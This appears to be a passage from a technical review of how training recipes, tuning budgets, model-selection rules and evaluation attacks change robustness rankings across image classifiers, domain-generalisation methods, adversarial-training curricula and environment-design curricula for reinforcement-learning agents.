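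Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, objected to Bai and colleagues' design, which cut DeiT's training from its usual 300 epochs to 100 and removed some of its regularisation. Bai and colleagues had also trained both networks for 300 epochs with DeiT's full recipe. DeiT-S then led ResNet-50 by 10.4 points on ImageNet-A, compared with 7.7 under the shared 100-epoch recipe, but it also had higher clean accuracy after the longer training. Its lead was only 1.6 points over ResNet-101, which matched its clean accuracy but had twice as many parameters. Comparing DeiT-S with a ResNet of similar accuracy rather than similar size therefore changed the lead more than tripling the training length did.

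Pinto and colleagues left every network's recipe alone and tested published models. They included ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that borrows both design features and training methods from transformers. These are accuracies, in per cent, for the large version of each network:

| Network | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-V2 (new photographs) | ImageNet-Sketch |
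|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L (convolutional) | 196 | 64.6 | 58.2 | 76.8 | 50.1 |
| Swin-L (transformer) | 195 | 64.2 | 59.5 | 76.7 | 48.9 |
| ViT-L/16 (transformer) | 304 | 61.5 | 47.1 | 74.3 | 46.0 |

ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L are within 1.3 points of each other on every test, while the two transformers differ by up to 12. Pinto and colleagues found no clear winner between convolutional networks and transformers. But this comparison can't isolate the effect of self-attention, because the networks also differ in recipe and in many design details. Results also depend on test settings, since different image preprocessing raised one small convolutional network's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 11.0% to 26.9%.

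Later results still depend on which transformer is tested. On the graded image changes of CNS-Bench, Dünkel and colleagues found ConvNeXt more robust than a basic vision transformer of similar size but less robust than DeiT3, a transformer with a modern recipe. Transformers tend to be more robust in studies that hold the training data fixed. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares models that OpenAI trained on the same images and captions, and finds the transformers more robust than the ResNets. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) tests driving systems in unfamiliar conditions. After training on the same drives, a transformer scored 57.2% and a convolutional network 40.4%. Giving the transformer features from a large pre-trained model raised its score to between 84.0% and 88.5%, a bigger gain than switching from the convolutional network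 to the transformer.

A shared recipe can handicap some networks, and the best way to address this objection is to compare the networks twice, once with a shared recipe and once with a recipe tuned for each network. If the same network performs best in both comparisons, the recipe probably doesn't explain its advantage. Few studies make both comparisons. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) trains each family with its customary recipe, then repeats the experiment with a newer recipe for four convolutional networks, which is a useful check within one family.

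Moving a recipe between architectures by rule of thumb is riskier. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) switched its classifiers from ResNet-50 to a transformer, changed the optimiser, divided the learning rate by 100 and multiplied weight decay by 10, all without retuning. Every baseline got substantially worse, while the new method's accuracy held up, so its lead grew. The new method may work better with transformers than the baselines do, or the converted settings may have suited it better.

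### Forty pre-trained networks with equal tuning time

The largest recent benchmark to tune each network separately is *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025). It adapts 40 pre-trained networks to six small image datasets, using either plain adversarial training or TRADES. For each of three ways of adapting the network, every combination of network, method and dataset got 140 minutes of tuning on one GPU. The networks have between 5 and 90 million parameters, so equal time gives the large ones fewer trials. The paper justifies equal time as closer to users' actual computing limits, whereas equal trials would have given large networks far more computation.

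Each adapted network faced clean images, three types of adversarial attack and common corruptions. After 50 epochs of training all the weights, a convolutional network came first on every dataset. The overall winner was the base-sized ConvNeXt trained with TRADES, which averaged 66.0% over all tests. But its lead over Swin, the transformer with the highest average, depended on pre-training:

| Network and pre-training data | Average with TRADES (%) | Average with plain adversarial training (%) |
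|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet-22k | 66.0 | 53.3 |
| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet-22k then ImageNet-1k | 56.7 | 50.4 |
| Swin-B, ImageNet-22k then ImageNet-1k | 60.2 | 55.9 |

When the pre-training data match, Swin-B has the higher average accuracy with both methods. With plain adversarial training, it even beats the better ConvNeXt-B. But the benchmark's main ranking adds up each network's ranks on the separate tests instead of averaging accuracies, and on that ranking ConvNeXt-B is narrowly ahead in all of these comparisons. Because the order depends on the measure, these results are weak grounds for calling either architecture more robust.

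The amount of training changed the order much more. These are places among the 80 pairings of a network with a training method:

| Network, pre-training and method | All weights, 50 epochs | All weights, 5 epochs | Last layer only, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B, ordinary, TRADES | 1st | below 8th | below 11th |
| ConvNeXt-T, adversarial, TRADES | 26th | 1st | 3rd |
| DeiT-S, adversarial, plain | 37th | below 3rd | 1st |

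Networks whose pre-training included adversarial examples took the top three places in both restricted settings. They start out partly robust, which helps most when there is little further training. When all the weights were trained for 50 epochs, the other networks had time to overtake them.

### Ordinary training against specialised methods on unseen sources

Researchers call each source of data a domain. The domains in the PACS dataset, for example, are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. In domain generalisation, researchers train a network on some domains and test it on another that was not used in training. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), pools the training domains and minimises the average loss. Specialised methods try to find patterns that hold in all the training domains.

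Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built a test suite called DomainBed to compare ordinary training with eight specialised methods on seven datasets. For each method and test domain, they trained a network with each of 20 random combinations of settings. They repeated the entire study three times with new settings, initial weights and data splits, so their error bars reflect chance in both the search and the training. They trained 45,900 networks in total.

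The search still needs a rule for choosing among the 20 networks. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three:

- **Training-domain validation** holds back a fifth of each training domain and picks the network with the highest accuracy on those images. It works well if the new domain resembles the old ones.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation** trains extra networks with the same settings, leaving out one training domain each time, and scores each network on the domain it missed. The settings with the best average are then used to train on all the training domains.
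- **Oracle selection** picks the network that does best on validation images from the test domain. Real users would have no such images, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz don't consider it a valid benchmark. They limited it to one look at the final checkpoint of each of the 20 networks, with no early stopping.

These are average accuracies over the seven datasets, in per cent, for ordinary training and four of the other methods:

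| Method | Training-domain | Leave-one-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| CORAL (matches feature averages and covariances across domains) | 67.2 | 63.9 | 69.1 |
| MMD (matches feature distributions more generally) | 66.8 | 64.7 | 69.4 |
| IRM (seeks features that suit one classifier in every domain) | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO (gives more weight to domains with larger errors) | 65.5 | 61.8 | 68.4 |

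No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point under any model selection rule. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on four datasets, including PACS, where it scored 85.7% against 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning, and they note that the older methods might improve with the same changes.

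The selection rule can also reverse a ranking. IRM is a point behind ordinary training with training-domain validation but 0.3 points ahead with oracle selection. The reversal comes entirely from Colored MNIST, a set of digits in which the link between colour and label changes between domains. A network that relies on colour scores well on validation images from the training domains but poorly on the test-domain images used for oracle selection. With oracle selection, IRM scores 70.2% on this dataset and ordinary training 58.5%. On the other six datasets, ordinary training leads by an average of 1.8 points.

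Mixing selection rules within one table is worse because it can reverse the ranking of two methods. Ordinary training beats group DRO under all three rules, but a paper that compared group DRO's oracle score (68.4%) with ordinary training's training-domain score (67.0%) would report a 1.4-point lead for group DRO.

### What happened to equal tuning after DomainBed

Later papers often kept DomainBed's datasets but searched fewer hyperparameter settings. *Model Ratatouille* (2022) tuned its own method over a narrower range and copied the scores for ordinary training and CORAL from the DomainBed paper. *PGrad* (2023) drew two combinations of settings per search instead of 20. Scores from a small search near good values aren't comparable with scores from a wider one, though the small search may be a sensible way to save computation.

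A 2026 replication shows how far copied scores can mislead. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) retrained ordinary ERM and a variant called IB-ERM on TerraIncognita, a set of wildlife-camera photographs from different locations:

| Accuracy on TerraIncognita (%) | Score from earlier work | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ERM | 46.1 | 49.0 |
| IB-ERM | 56.4 | 50.3 |
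| Lead of IB-ERM | 10.3 | 1.3 |

Almost all of the lead disappeared when a single team trained both methods. On OfficeHome, a set of pictures of everyday objects, the retrained IB-ERM was 1.5 points behind the other method.

Other recent work suggests that rankings also depend on the pre-trained network and the amount of labelled data. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) varied both and found that the order of the baselines changed significantly, although its own method still ranked first. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025), a method that uses information about each domain usually beat ordinary training on PACS, but the margin shrank as the networks got larger. An advantage measured on a small network may therefore be much smaller on the larger networks people now use.

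DomainBed's protocol remains in use. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) follows it, using training-domain validation and a fixed training length of 5,000 updates, or 15,000 on the largest dataset.

### Stopping time and accuracy on the worst group

Average accuracy can hide a failure on a small part of the data. Researchers use CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, to train networks to recognise blond hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men, so a network can do well on average while often misclassifying them. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group the model classifies worst.

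Group DRO, which DomainBed applied to domains, was designed for this problem. It minimises the loss of the worst group g:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, compared it with ordinary training on CelebA. These are worst-group test accuracies, in per cent:

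| Training | Ordinary | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Until the network fits the training images | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Same, with a strong penalty on large weights | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Stopped early | 25.0 | 88.3 |

The methods perform similarly after long training because a network that fits every training image has almost no loss in any group, which satisfies both objectives however it performs on new images. A strong penalty or early stopping prevents a perfect fit and creates a trade-off between groups. Ordinary training then loses accuracy on the rare group, while group DRO preserves it. Average accuracy stayed between 91.8% and 95.8% in all six cases, so the average alone would not have shown this difference.

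The size of group DRO's lead also depends on how well the researcher tunes ordinary training. Sagawa and colleagues later searched over penalties and stopping times for both methods. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, gave each method 50 random combinations of learning rate, weight decay and batch size, and ran each combination five times. Both teams chose the stopping epoch by worst-group validation accuracy:

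| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Ordinary, Sagawa | Group DRO, Sagawa | Ordinary, Idrissi | Group DRO, Idrissi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds on misleading backgrounds) | 63.7 | 91.4 | 85.5 | 87.1 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 88.9 | 79.7 | 86.9 |
| MultiNLI (pairs of sentences) | 66.4 | 77.7 | 67.6 | 78.0 |

The lead fell from 27.7 points to 1.6 on Waterbirds and from 41.1 to 7.2 on CelebA. The wider search is a likely reason, though the two teams' code may also have differed. The lead hardly changed on MultiNLI, so that result is the best evidence here for a real advantage.

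Idrissi and colleagues' search relied on validation images with group labels, which are expensive to collect. When they chose models by average validation accuracy instead, every method got worse, but by very different amounts. With group labels, group DRO averaged 80.5% over four datasets, compared with 78.8% for a simpler method that discards training examples until all groups are the same size. Without the labels, the simpler method led by 68.4% to 65.6%. Just Train Twice, which retrains with extra weight on the first network's mistakes, fell from 0.6 points ahead of ordinary training to 3.5 points behind.

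Discarding examples also made the stopping time less important. In a simulated example, Idrissi and colleagues found that keeping all the data and instead drawing from rare groups more often worked only with careful early stopping, because the network eventually memorised the rare examples. Comparing the two methods after long training would therefore favour discarding. Checkpoint choice matters on real data too, since *What You See is What You Get* (2022) found that worst-group test accuracy on CelebA could fluctuate widely during training.

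Regularisation remains a confounder in newer work. *Elastic Representation* (2025) introduces a penalty on a network's internal features and finds that adding it improves the worst-group accuracy of every method tested, on all three datasets.

Even with equal tuning, worst-group rankings are less certain than average ones, because each group contains only part of the test data and the group that scores worst can vary by chance. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) measured this for language-model prompts rather than training methods. On CivilComments, a set of online comments, the group that scored worst stayed worst in fewer than half of the random resamplings of the test data. Only 60% of the worst-group differences between prompts that looked clear on one half of the data held on the other half, compared with 89% for an accuracy measure averaged over the groups.

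## Curricula over attack strength and example difficulty

Ordinary adversarial training uses full-strength attacks from the first epoch, when the network can barely classify clean images. A curriculum starts with weaker attacks. It can add attack steps over time, raise the perturbation limit, or stop each attack soon after it fools the network. All three change the average strength of the attacks, and some change how much computation training takes. A curriculum's better results over ordinary adversarial training are therefore not enough to show that the order of the attacks helped.

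### Adding attack steps

Cai, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, measured an attack's strength by its number of PGD steps, k. Each step has size ε/k, so every attack can just reach the limit, and those with more steps can change direction more often. Training follows this rule:

1. Start at k = 0, which means clean images.
2. Train for one epoch on images attacked with k steps.
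3. Run every attack of up to k steps on validation images, and record the share that the network classifies correctly under all of them.
4. If that share hasn't improved for 10 epochs, go back to the best weights and raise k by one. Otherwise, repeat from step 2.
5. Stop after the lesson with the largest k, which is 7 for CIFAR-10.

The full method has two additions. Batch mixing fills each batch with equal numbers of images attacked at every strength so far, to keep the network from forgetting the weaker attacks. Quantisation here means rounding each colour value of a test image to 4 bits before the network sees it. These are accuracies, in per cent, for a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10:

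| Training | Attacks of up to 7 steps | Wider set of attacks | Wider set, with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial | 45.8 | 45.4 | 46.3 |
| Curriculum | 67.5 | 41.1 | 62.8 |
| Curriculum and batch mixing | 73.4 | 2.9 | 65.9 |

The wider set includes PGD with up to 100 steps, transferred attacks and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a different objective to search for alterations. The curriculum leads by 21.7 points against the attacks used in training but trails by 4.3 against the wider set. Adding batch mixing makes this contrast much larger. The networks had apparently learned to withstand attacks with particular step counts, much as collapsed single-step networks overfit to particular step sizes.

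The paper's main result, 65.9% compared with 45.4%, therefore depends on rounding. With a limit of 8/255, rounding to 16 levels leaves the attacker about two possible levels for each colour value. It also makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, which can cause gradient masking. The transferred attacks partly guard against this, but Cai and colleagues note that other researchers had easily broken rounding when it was the only defence.

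### Stopping attacks once they succeed

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, proposed friendly adversarial training. They argue that a full-strength attack can push an image so far into another class's territory that the network can't fit both classes. Their version of PGD checks the network's prediction before each step:

1. If the network still classifies the image correctly, take another step.
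2. If the network is wrong, take another step only if some of the τ extra steps remain, and use one up.
3. Stop when the network is wrong and no extra steps remain, or after K steps in total.

With K = 10 and τ = 1, an attack that first fools the network at step 3 normally ends at step 4. Setting τ to K gives ordinary PGD.

This curriculum needs no schedule, because an untrained network is easy to fool, so attacks are short at first and lengthen as the network becomes more robust. Zhang and colleagues also saw the average number of attack steps jump at epochs 60 and 90, when they cut the learning rate. Changing the learning-rate schedule therefore changes the curriculum too.

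They compared methods on a wide 32-layer ResNet, copying the first two rows below from another team's 2019 evaluation (accuracies in per cent):

| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 87.3 | 45.8 | 46.8 |
| Curriculum adversarial training | 77.4 | 46.1 | 42.3 |
| Friendly, training limit 8/255 | 89.3 | 46.1 | 46.8 |
| Friendly, training limit 16/255 | 87.0 | 49.9 | 48.7 |

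The 20-point lead over PGD training that the original paper reported for curriculum adversarial training disappears in this table. The results come from a different network, so this isn't an exact replication, but it is good reason to doubt the original gain.

At the usual perturbation limit, friendly training adds 2 points of clean accuracy and hardly changes the robust scores. Its robust scores improve when the training limit is doubled. The table doesn't include PGD training at the doubled limit, but in separate tests on an 18-layer ResNet, PGD training broke down above about 15/255. Friendly training may therefore be most useful for making training work at larger limits.

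### How the verdict changes under AutoAttack

Pang and colleagues tested friendly training and a growing perturbation limit on an 18-layer ResNet, training for 110 epochs on CIFAR-10 and keeping the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy. In the friendly runs, τ increased by one at each of two chosen epochs. Accuracies are in per cent:

| Training | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
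| No curriculum | 82.52 | 53.58 | 48.51 |
| Friendly, τ raised at epochs 40 and 70 | 86.52 | 52.65 | 46.60 |
| Friendly, τ raised at epochs 40 and 100 | 86.56 | 53.22 | 46.04 |
| Friendly, τ raised at epochs 60 and 100 | 85.67 | 52.90 | 45.96 |
| Limit grows over first 10 epochs | 82.64 | 53.65 | 48.44 |
| Limit grows over first 15 epochs | 82.75 | 53.27 | 48.17 |
| Limit grows over first 20 epochs | 82.78 | 53.62 | 48.48 |

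Friendly training raises clean accuracy by 3 to 4 points. It lowers robust accuracy by less than a point under PGD-10, but by 1.9 to 2.6 points under AutoAttack, which is well beyond the variation between seeds that Pang and colleagues measured for TRADES. PGD-10 overstates the robustness of every network in the table, and the overstatement is larger for the networks trained with friendly training.

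Friendly training may still be the better choice for some users. Suppose a share p of a system's inputs are attacked images and the rest are clean. Compared with no curriculum, the first friendly recipe changes overall accuracy by

$$4.00\,(1-p) - 1.91\,p$$

points, which is positive when p is below about 0.68. It is therefore more accurate overall unless attackers alter more than two thirds of the images. A comparison of robustness alone would rank it lower.

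*Generalist++* (2025) still includes friendly training as a baseline, but it trains each method with that method's public code, so differences in training recipe may affect the ranking.

### Growing the perturbation limit

Pang and colleagues trained networks from random weights, and gradually raising the perturbation limit changed none of their scores by more than 0.35 points. Raising the limit gradually matters far more when researchers take a network that has had ordinary pre-training and fine-tune it to be robust.

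Ngnawé, Heuillet and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models*, found that full-strength attacks could keep a non-robust pretrained network from learning the new task for many epochs. To avoid this, their schedule keeps the perturbation limit at zero for 12 epochs, raises it linearly until epoch 37, and holds it at full strength until epoch 50. They tested it on six networks and five datasets. It improved robust accuracy in 21 of the 30 combinations at a limit of 4/255, and in nearly all at 8/255. Clean accuracy improved in every case.

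The paper also tests several alternatives, which makes it unusually informative. These accuracies, in per cent, are for the Swin transformer learning to recognise car models. Robust accuracy is under an adaptive version of PGD:

| Perturbation limit during training | Clean (4/255) | Robust (4/255) | Clean (8/255) | Robust (8/255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full throughout | 60.2 | 31.9 | 6.5 | 3.2 |
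| Zero for 12 epochs, then full | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Random in each epoch | 70.9 | 35.3 | 53.7 | 11.3 |
| Rising steadily over all 50 epochs | 82.3 | 40.3 | 75.4 | 19.9 |
| Zero for 12 epochs, full from epoch 37 | 84.7 | 43.2 | 78.0 | 23.5 |

The most useful comparison is between the random limit and the steady rise, because both spread the limits evenly between zero and the maximum, which makes the attacks about equally strong on average. Putting the limits in increasing order adds 5.0 points of robust accuracy at 4/255 and 8.6 at 8/255. Some of this gain may come from the final epochs, when the rising limit is close to its maximum and the random one could be anywhere in the range. The results also vary between runs, since another table in the paper gives 5.6% instead of 3.2% for full-strength training at 8/255.

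This gain holds under AutoAttack, unlike the apparent advantage of friendly training. At 4/255 on the car dataset, the network trained with the schedule scores 42.0%, and the one trained at full strength scores 29.9%.

The ranking depends on pre-training. When Ngnawé and colleagues started from an adversarially pre-trained Swin network, training with full-strength attacks gave 56.5% robust accuracy on aircraft images at 4/255, while the schedule gave 49.9%. The schedule's early epochs on clean images may have undone some of the network's initial robustness.

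Whether a schedule helps can also depend on the measure. Ngnawé and colleagues favour "expected robustness", the average accuracy over all attack strengths from zero to the target. For Swin on dog breeds, the schedule lowers robust accuracy at 4/255 from 26.9% to 24.3% but raises expected robustness from 44.2% to 48.5%. Expected robustness rises because it includes accuracy on clean and lightly attacked images.

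They tuned the learning rate and weight decay only for full-strength training and reused those values for the schedule, which should favour the baseline. But every run lasted 50 epochs, and on the aircraft data the full-strength network began to learn only after epoch 30, so it might catch up in a longer run.

Other recent work has fewer controls. In *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026), removing the gradual increase in attack strength made training erratic and lowered both clean and robust accuracy. This is evidence that the method needs a gentle start, but a random order might also provide one. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) gradually increases disturbances to the network's weights and tunes both their final strength and the length of the increase. A baseline with constant disturbances tunes only their strength, so the curriculum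 may benefit from having more settings to search. For agents, *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does compare its curriculum with both a steady increase and random strengths.

### Ordering examples by difficulty

A curriculum can also leave the images unaltered and show the easy ones first. *When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur, 2020), the largest test of this idea, measured ordinary test accuracy, but its design also suits robustness studies.

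Wu and colleagues scored each image by how reliably networks trained without it classify it. A pacing function set how many images were in use at each point in training. For example, training might start with the easiest 20% and reach the full set 40% of the way through. They tried 180 pacing functions, each with images ordered easiest first, hardest first and randomly. In the random order, the training set grows at the same pace, but images are added regardless of difficulty.

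They ran every combination with three seeds, so the best of the 540 averages would look good even if curricula did nothing. To correct for this, they also trained 540 networks in the ordinary way, divided them into 180 groups of three, and used the best group's average as the baseline.

With full-length training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, no order significantly beat this baseline. On CIFAR-10 the best average came from a random order. The results changed when training was very short:

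| Training steps | Approximate epochs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 17,600 | 50 | No benefit from any order |
| 1,760 | 5 | Easiest first helps |
| 352 | 1 | Easiest first helps, and random order also beats ordinary training |

At 352 steps, then, some of the benefit comes from repeating a small set of images before adding more, regardless of their difficulty. Without the random order for comparison, researchers would attribute the entire benefit to the curriculum.

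Easiest-first training also helped when Wu and colleagues scrambled 20% to 80% of the labels. At 20% and 60%, the best pacing functions left the mislabelled images out for the whole run. The benefit comes from filtering the data, so a method that removed bad labels before training might work as well.

Saglietti, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2021), in *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks*, offer a reason why the benefit of a curriculum fades in long runs. They analyse a simple network whose loss has a single minimum. If the network trains on easy examples and then on hard ones until it converges, it reaches the same minimum for the hard examples as it would have without the easy phase. If it sees each example only once, however, the curriculum speeds up learning.

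Deep networks have many minima, so the argument doesn't carry over to them exactly. In the theory's single-pass setting, hardest-first training could look best when the initial weights were too large, but easiest-first usually did better once Saglietti and colleagues had optimised the settings. Comparing the two orders under one untuned recipe could therefore rank them wrongly.

### Order and exposure in the 2026 transport study

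In *Curriculum Learning as Transport*, Shin and Alvarez-Melis (2026) separated the order of examples from how often each difficulty level appears. They trained mostly small transformers on 12 artificial tasks, such as finding the parity of a string of bits. They varied one source of difficulty at a time, which gave 33 conditions, each with three training budgets and ten seeds.

They compared ordinary training, which samples all levels equally throughout, with two curricula, linear and transport, that move from mostly easy to mostly hard examples. For example, if there are five levels and training moves from only level 1 to only level 5, the linear curriculum is drawing half its examples from level 1 and half from level 5 at the halfway point. The transport curriculum is drawing them all from level 3, because it moves through the levels in between.

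| Budget and training | Overall accuracy (%) | Accuracy on hardest level (%) | Conditions won overall | Conditions won on hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, ordinary | 56.6 | 39.9 | 13 | 6 |
| Small, linear | 55.4 | 46.4 | 7 | 12 |
| Small, transport | 56.6 | 46.3 | 13 | 15 |
| Medium, ordinary | 79.2 | 66.1 | 11 | 5 |
| Medium, linear | 78.8 | 72.6 | 10 | 16 |
| Medium, transport | 79.7 | 72.1 | 12 | 12 |
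| Large, ordinary | 92.7 | 86.0 | 6 | 1 |
| Large, linear | 92.9 | 89.6 | 12 | 13 |
| Large, transport | 93.2 | 89.7 | 16 | 19 |

As with friendly training, the ranking depends on the measure used. Ordinary training has higher overall accuracy than the linear curriculum at the small and medium budgets, but lower at the large one. On the hardest level, both curricula beat ordinary training at every budget.

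Shin and Alvarez-Melis then tested whether order explained the gains on hard examples. One control sampled each level as often overall as the transport curriculum did, but in a constant mixture, and it did not produce those gains. Another ran the curriculum backwards, from hard to easy. On the hardest level, the forward order beat the reverse in 92 of 99 combinations of condition and budget.

This is stronger evidence that order matters than Wu and colleagues found, but differences between the studies could explain this. Wu and colleagues' curricula usually ended with the full set of images, while these end with mostly hard examples, and the artificial tasks have much cleaner difficulty levels than photographs. Effects were much weaker when Shin and Alvarez-Melis fine-tuned pre-trained language models on real data. Their hardest level consists of difficult but unaltered inputs, and none of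 the networks faced an adversarial attack, so these results are about accuracy on hard cases.

### Controls for a curriculum claim

Each result above has at least one explanation other than the order of training. A researcher who claims that a curriculum improves robustness can test the main ones with five comparisons:

| Compare the curriculum with | Explanation this tests |
|---|---|
| No curriculum, for the same number of epochs | The rest of the recipe produces the score |
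| The same attack strengths or pacing, in random order | Weaker attacks or a growing training set produce the gain |
| The reverse order | Any gradual change would work |
| No curriculum, with the same attack computation | The gain disappears when both methods cost the same |
| All of these at a second training length | The curriculum only speeds up early learning |

For attack strength, the random control can shuffle the limits between epochs, roughly as Ngnawé and colleagues' random limit does. Another option is a constant mixture, which Cai and colleagues tested by training on all attack strengths together from the start, with rounding at test time. On CIFAR-10, their 50-layer ResNet scored 39.9% with the mixture and 65.9% with the curriculum, but on SVHN the scores were much closer, at 72.7% and 75.7%.

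A run in the reverse order that ends on clean images may lose robustness simply because its last epochs contain no attacks. The comparison is fairer if every order ends with the same number of epochs at full attack strength.

Matching computation matters most for friendly training. If its attacks average 4 steps instead of 10, each update takes 5 gradient computations rather than 11, so 110 epochs use as much computation as 50 epochs of PGD training. The 50-epoch run needs its own complete learning-rate schedule, and both runs need the same checkpoint rule.

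All the runs should be evaluated with AutoAttack, and each version should get the same number of tuning trials, counting those spent on the curriculum's own settings. With five seeds, the curriculum and its four comparison versions require 25 training runs at each length, or 50 for two lengths. Among the adversarial curricula above, Ngnawé and colleagues' schedule comes closest to meeting these standards, but it lacks a reverse-order comparison and a second training length.

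## Curricula that choose training environments for agents

An agent's curriculum can choose whole environments instead of attack strengths. A walking robot might train first on gentle slopes and later on stairs and ditches. In unsupervised environment design, a program called the teacher chooses the environments while the agent, called the student, learns. Each environment the teacher can choose is called a level, such as one arrangement of walls in a maze. The usual baseline, domain randomisation, picks levels at random, so it also serves as the random-order control needed to test any claim about a curriculum.

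Published comparisons disagree about how much these teachers improve on random levels, partly because researchers count training in different units.

### Regret and its estimates

A teacher that looked for levels where the student does badly would soon settle on impossible ones, such as mazes with no route to the goal. Most methods therefore look for high regret, which is the gap between the best achievable return on a level and the student's own return:

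$$\mathrm{Regret}(\pi,\theta) = U(\pi^*_\theta,\theta) - U(\pi,\theta)$$

Here θ is the level, π is the student's policy (its rule for choosing actions), π*_θ is the best possible policy for that level, and U is the expected return. If the best policy has an expected return of 0.9 on a maze and the student's has 0.3, the regret is 0.6. The regret on an impossible maze is zero, because even the best policy gets a return of zero there.

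In theory, the teacher and student play a game in which the teacher tries to raise the student's regret and the student tries to lower it. If they reach an equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone, the student's largest regret on any level is as small as possible. With suitable rewards, the student can then solve every solvable level. Real training may never reach an equilibrium. Calculating regret also requires the best achievable return, which is usually unknown, so practical methods only estimate regret.

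Two common estimates use the student's value function V, which predicts the return it will get from its current situation. Maximum Monte Carlo, or MaxMC, takes the highest return the student has ever earned on the level and averages its distance from these predictions over an episode of T steps:

$$\mathrm{MaxMC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\big(R_{\max} - V(o_t)\big)$$

where o_t is what the student observes at step t. Positive value loss, or PVL, averages the amounts by which results beat the predictions and counts disappointing results as zero.

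Both estimates are less accurate when the student's predictions are poor. Suppose the student always earns 0.9 on a level, the best possible return, but keeps predicting 0.5. Its regret is zero, but MaxMC gives the level a score of 0.4, so the teacher may keep choosing a level that the student has already mastered.

### How the main methods choose levels

Coward, Beukman and Foerster (2024), in *JaxUED*, a programming library for this field, implement five methods:

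- Domain randomisation draws random levels, has the student play them and updates the student.
- PAIRED trains three agents. One builds a level, and the other two, the protagonist and the antagonist, both play it. The antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return is the regret estimate, and the builder receives it as a reward.
- Prioritised level replay (PLR) keeps a buffer of high-scoring levels. In each round it either tries new random levels, storing those with high scores, or replays stored ones, favouring levels with high scores and levels it has not used recently. The student learns in both kinds of round.
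- Robust PLR works the same way, but the student learns only from replayed levels. It plays new levels just to give them a score.
- ACCEL adds editing to robust PLR. After each replay it makes small changes to the levels, such as adding or removing walls, has the student play the edited versions without learning, and stores those with high scores.

Robust PLR trains the student only on the selected levels because the theoretical guarantee requires it, which leaves it less data to learn from. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) points out that PLR can replay only levels that the random generator has already produced. ACCEL edits levels, so it can build harder ones step by step.

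### Counting updates or interactions

Here, an update is one round of learning from a batch of play, and an interaction is one environment step. Robust PLR and ACCEL use many interactions on levels that the student does not learn from, so for the same number of updates they need more interactions than a method that learns from every level it plays.

Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, introduced ACCEL and plotted its results against updates. In their maze experiments, one round of play ran 32 copies of the environment for 256 steps each, which makes 8,192 interactions. According to Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, robust PLR uses twice as many interactions as ordinary training and robust ACCEL three times as many. (They use "robust ACCEL" for the original method, and "ACCEL" for a version that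 also learns from new and edited levels.) With these factors and rounds of 8,192 interactions, a budget of 300 million interactions gives:

| Method | Interactions per update | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 8,192 | 36,600 |
| PAIRED, counting both players | 16,384 | 18,300 |
| Robust PLR | 16,384 | 18,300 |
| Robust ACCEL | 24,576 | 12,200 |

Robust ACCEL therefore gets a third as many updates as domain randomisation when the two are compared at equal interactions, and three times as many interactions when they are compared at equal updates.

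The exact factors depend on the replay rate p, the fraction of the time that the method picks a stored level instead of a new one. Robust PLR needs 1/p rounds of play per update, and ACCEL needs 1/p + 1 because an editing round follows every replay. A rate of 0.5 gives the factors of two and three. Parker-Holder and colleagues used 0.5 for PLR but 0.8 for ACCEL in mazes, which lowers ACCEL's factor to 2.25.

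Over 20,000 updates, the PLR runs used 327 million interactions and the ACCEL runs used 369 million. Domain randomisation would have needed about 164 million. Average success on 12 test mazes was 62% for domain randomisation, 71% for PLR, and 88% and 90% for two versions of ACCEL. The difference in interactions is unlikely to explain ACCEL's lead over PLR, because the two used similar numbers. It may explain part of ACCEL's lead over domain randomisation, which had less than half as many interactions as ACCEL and might have improved with more.

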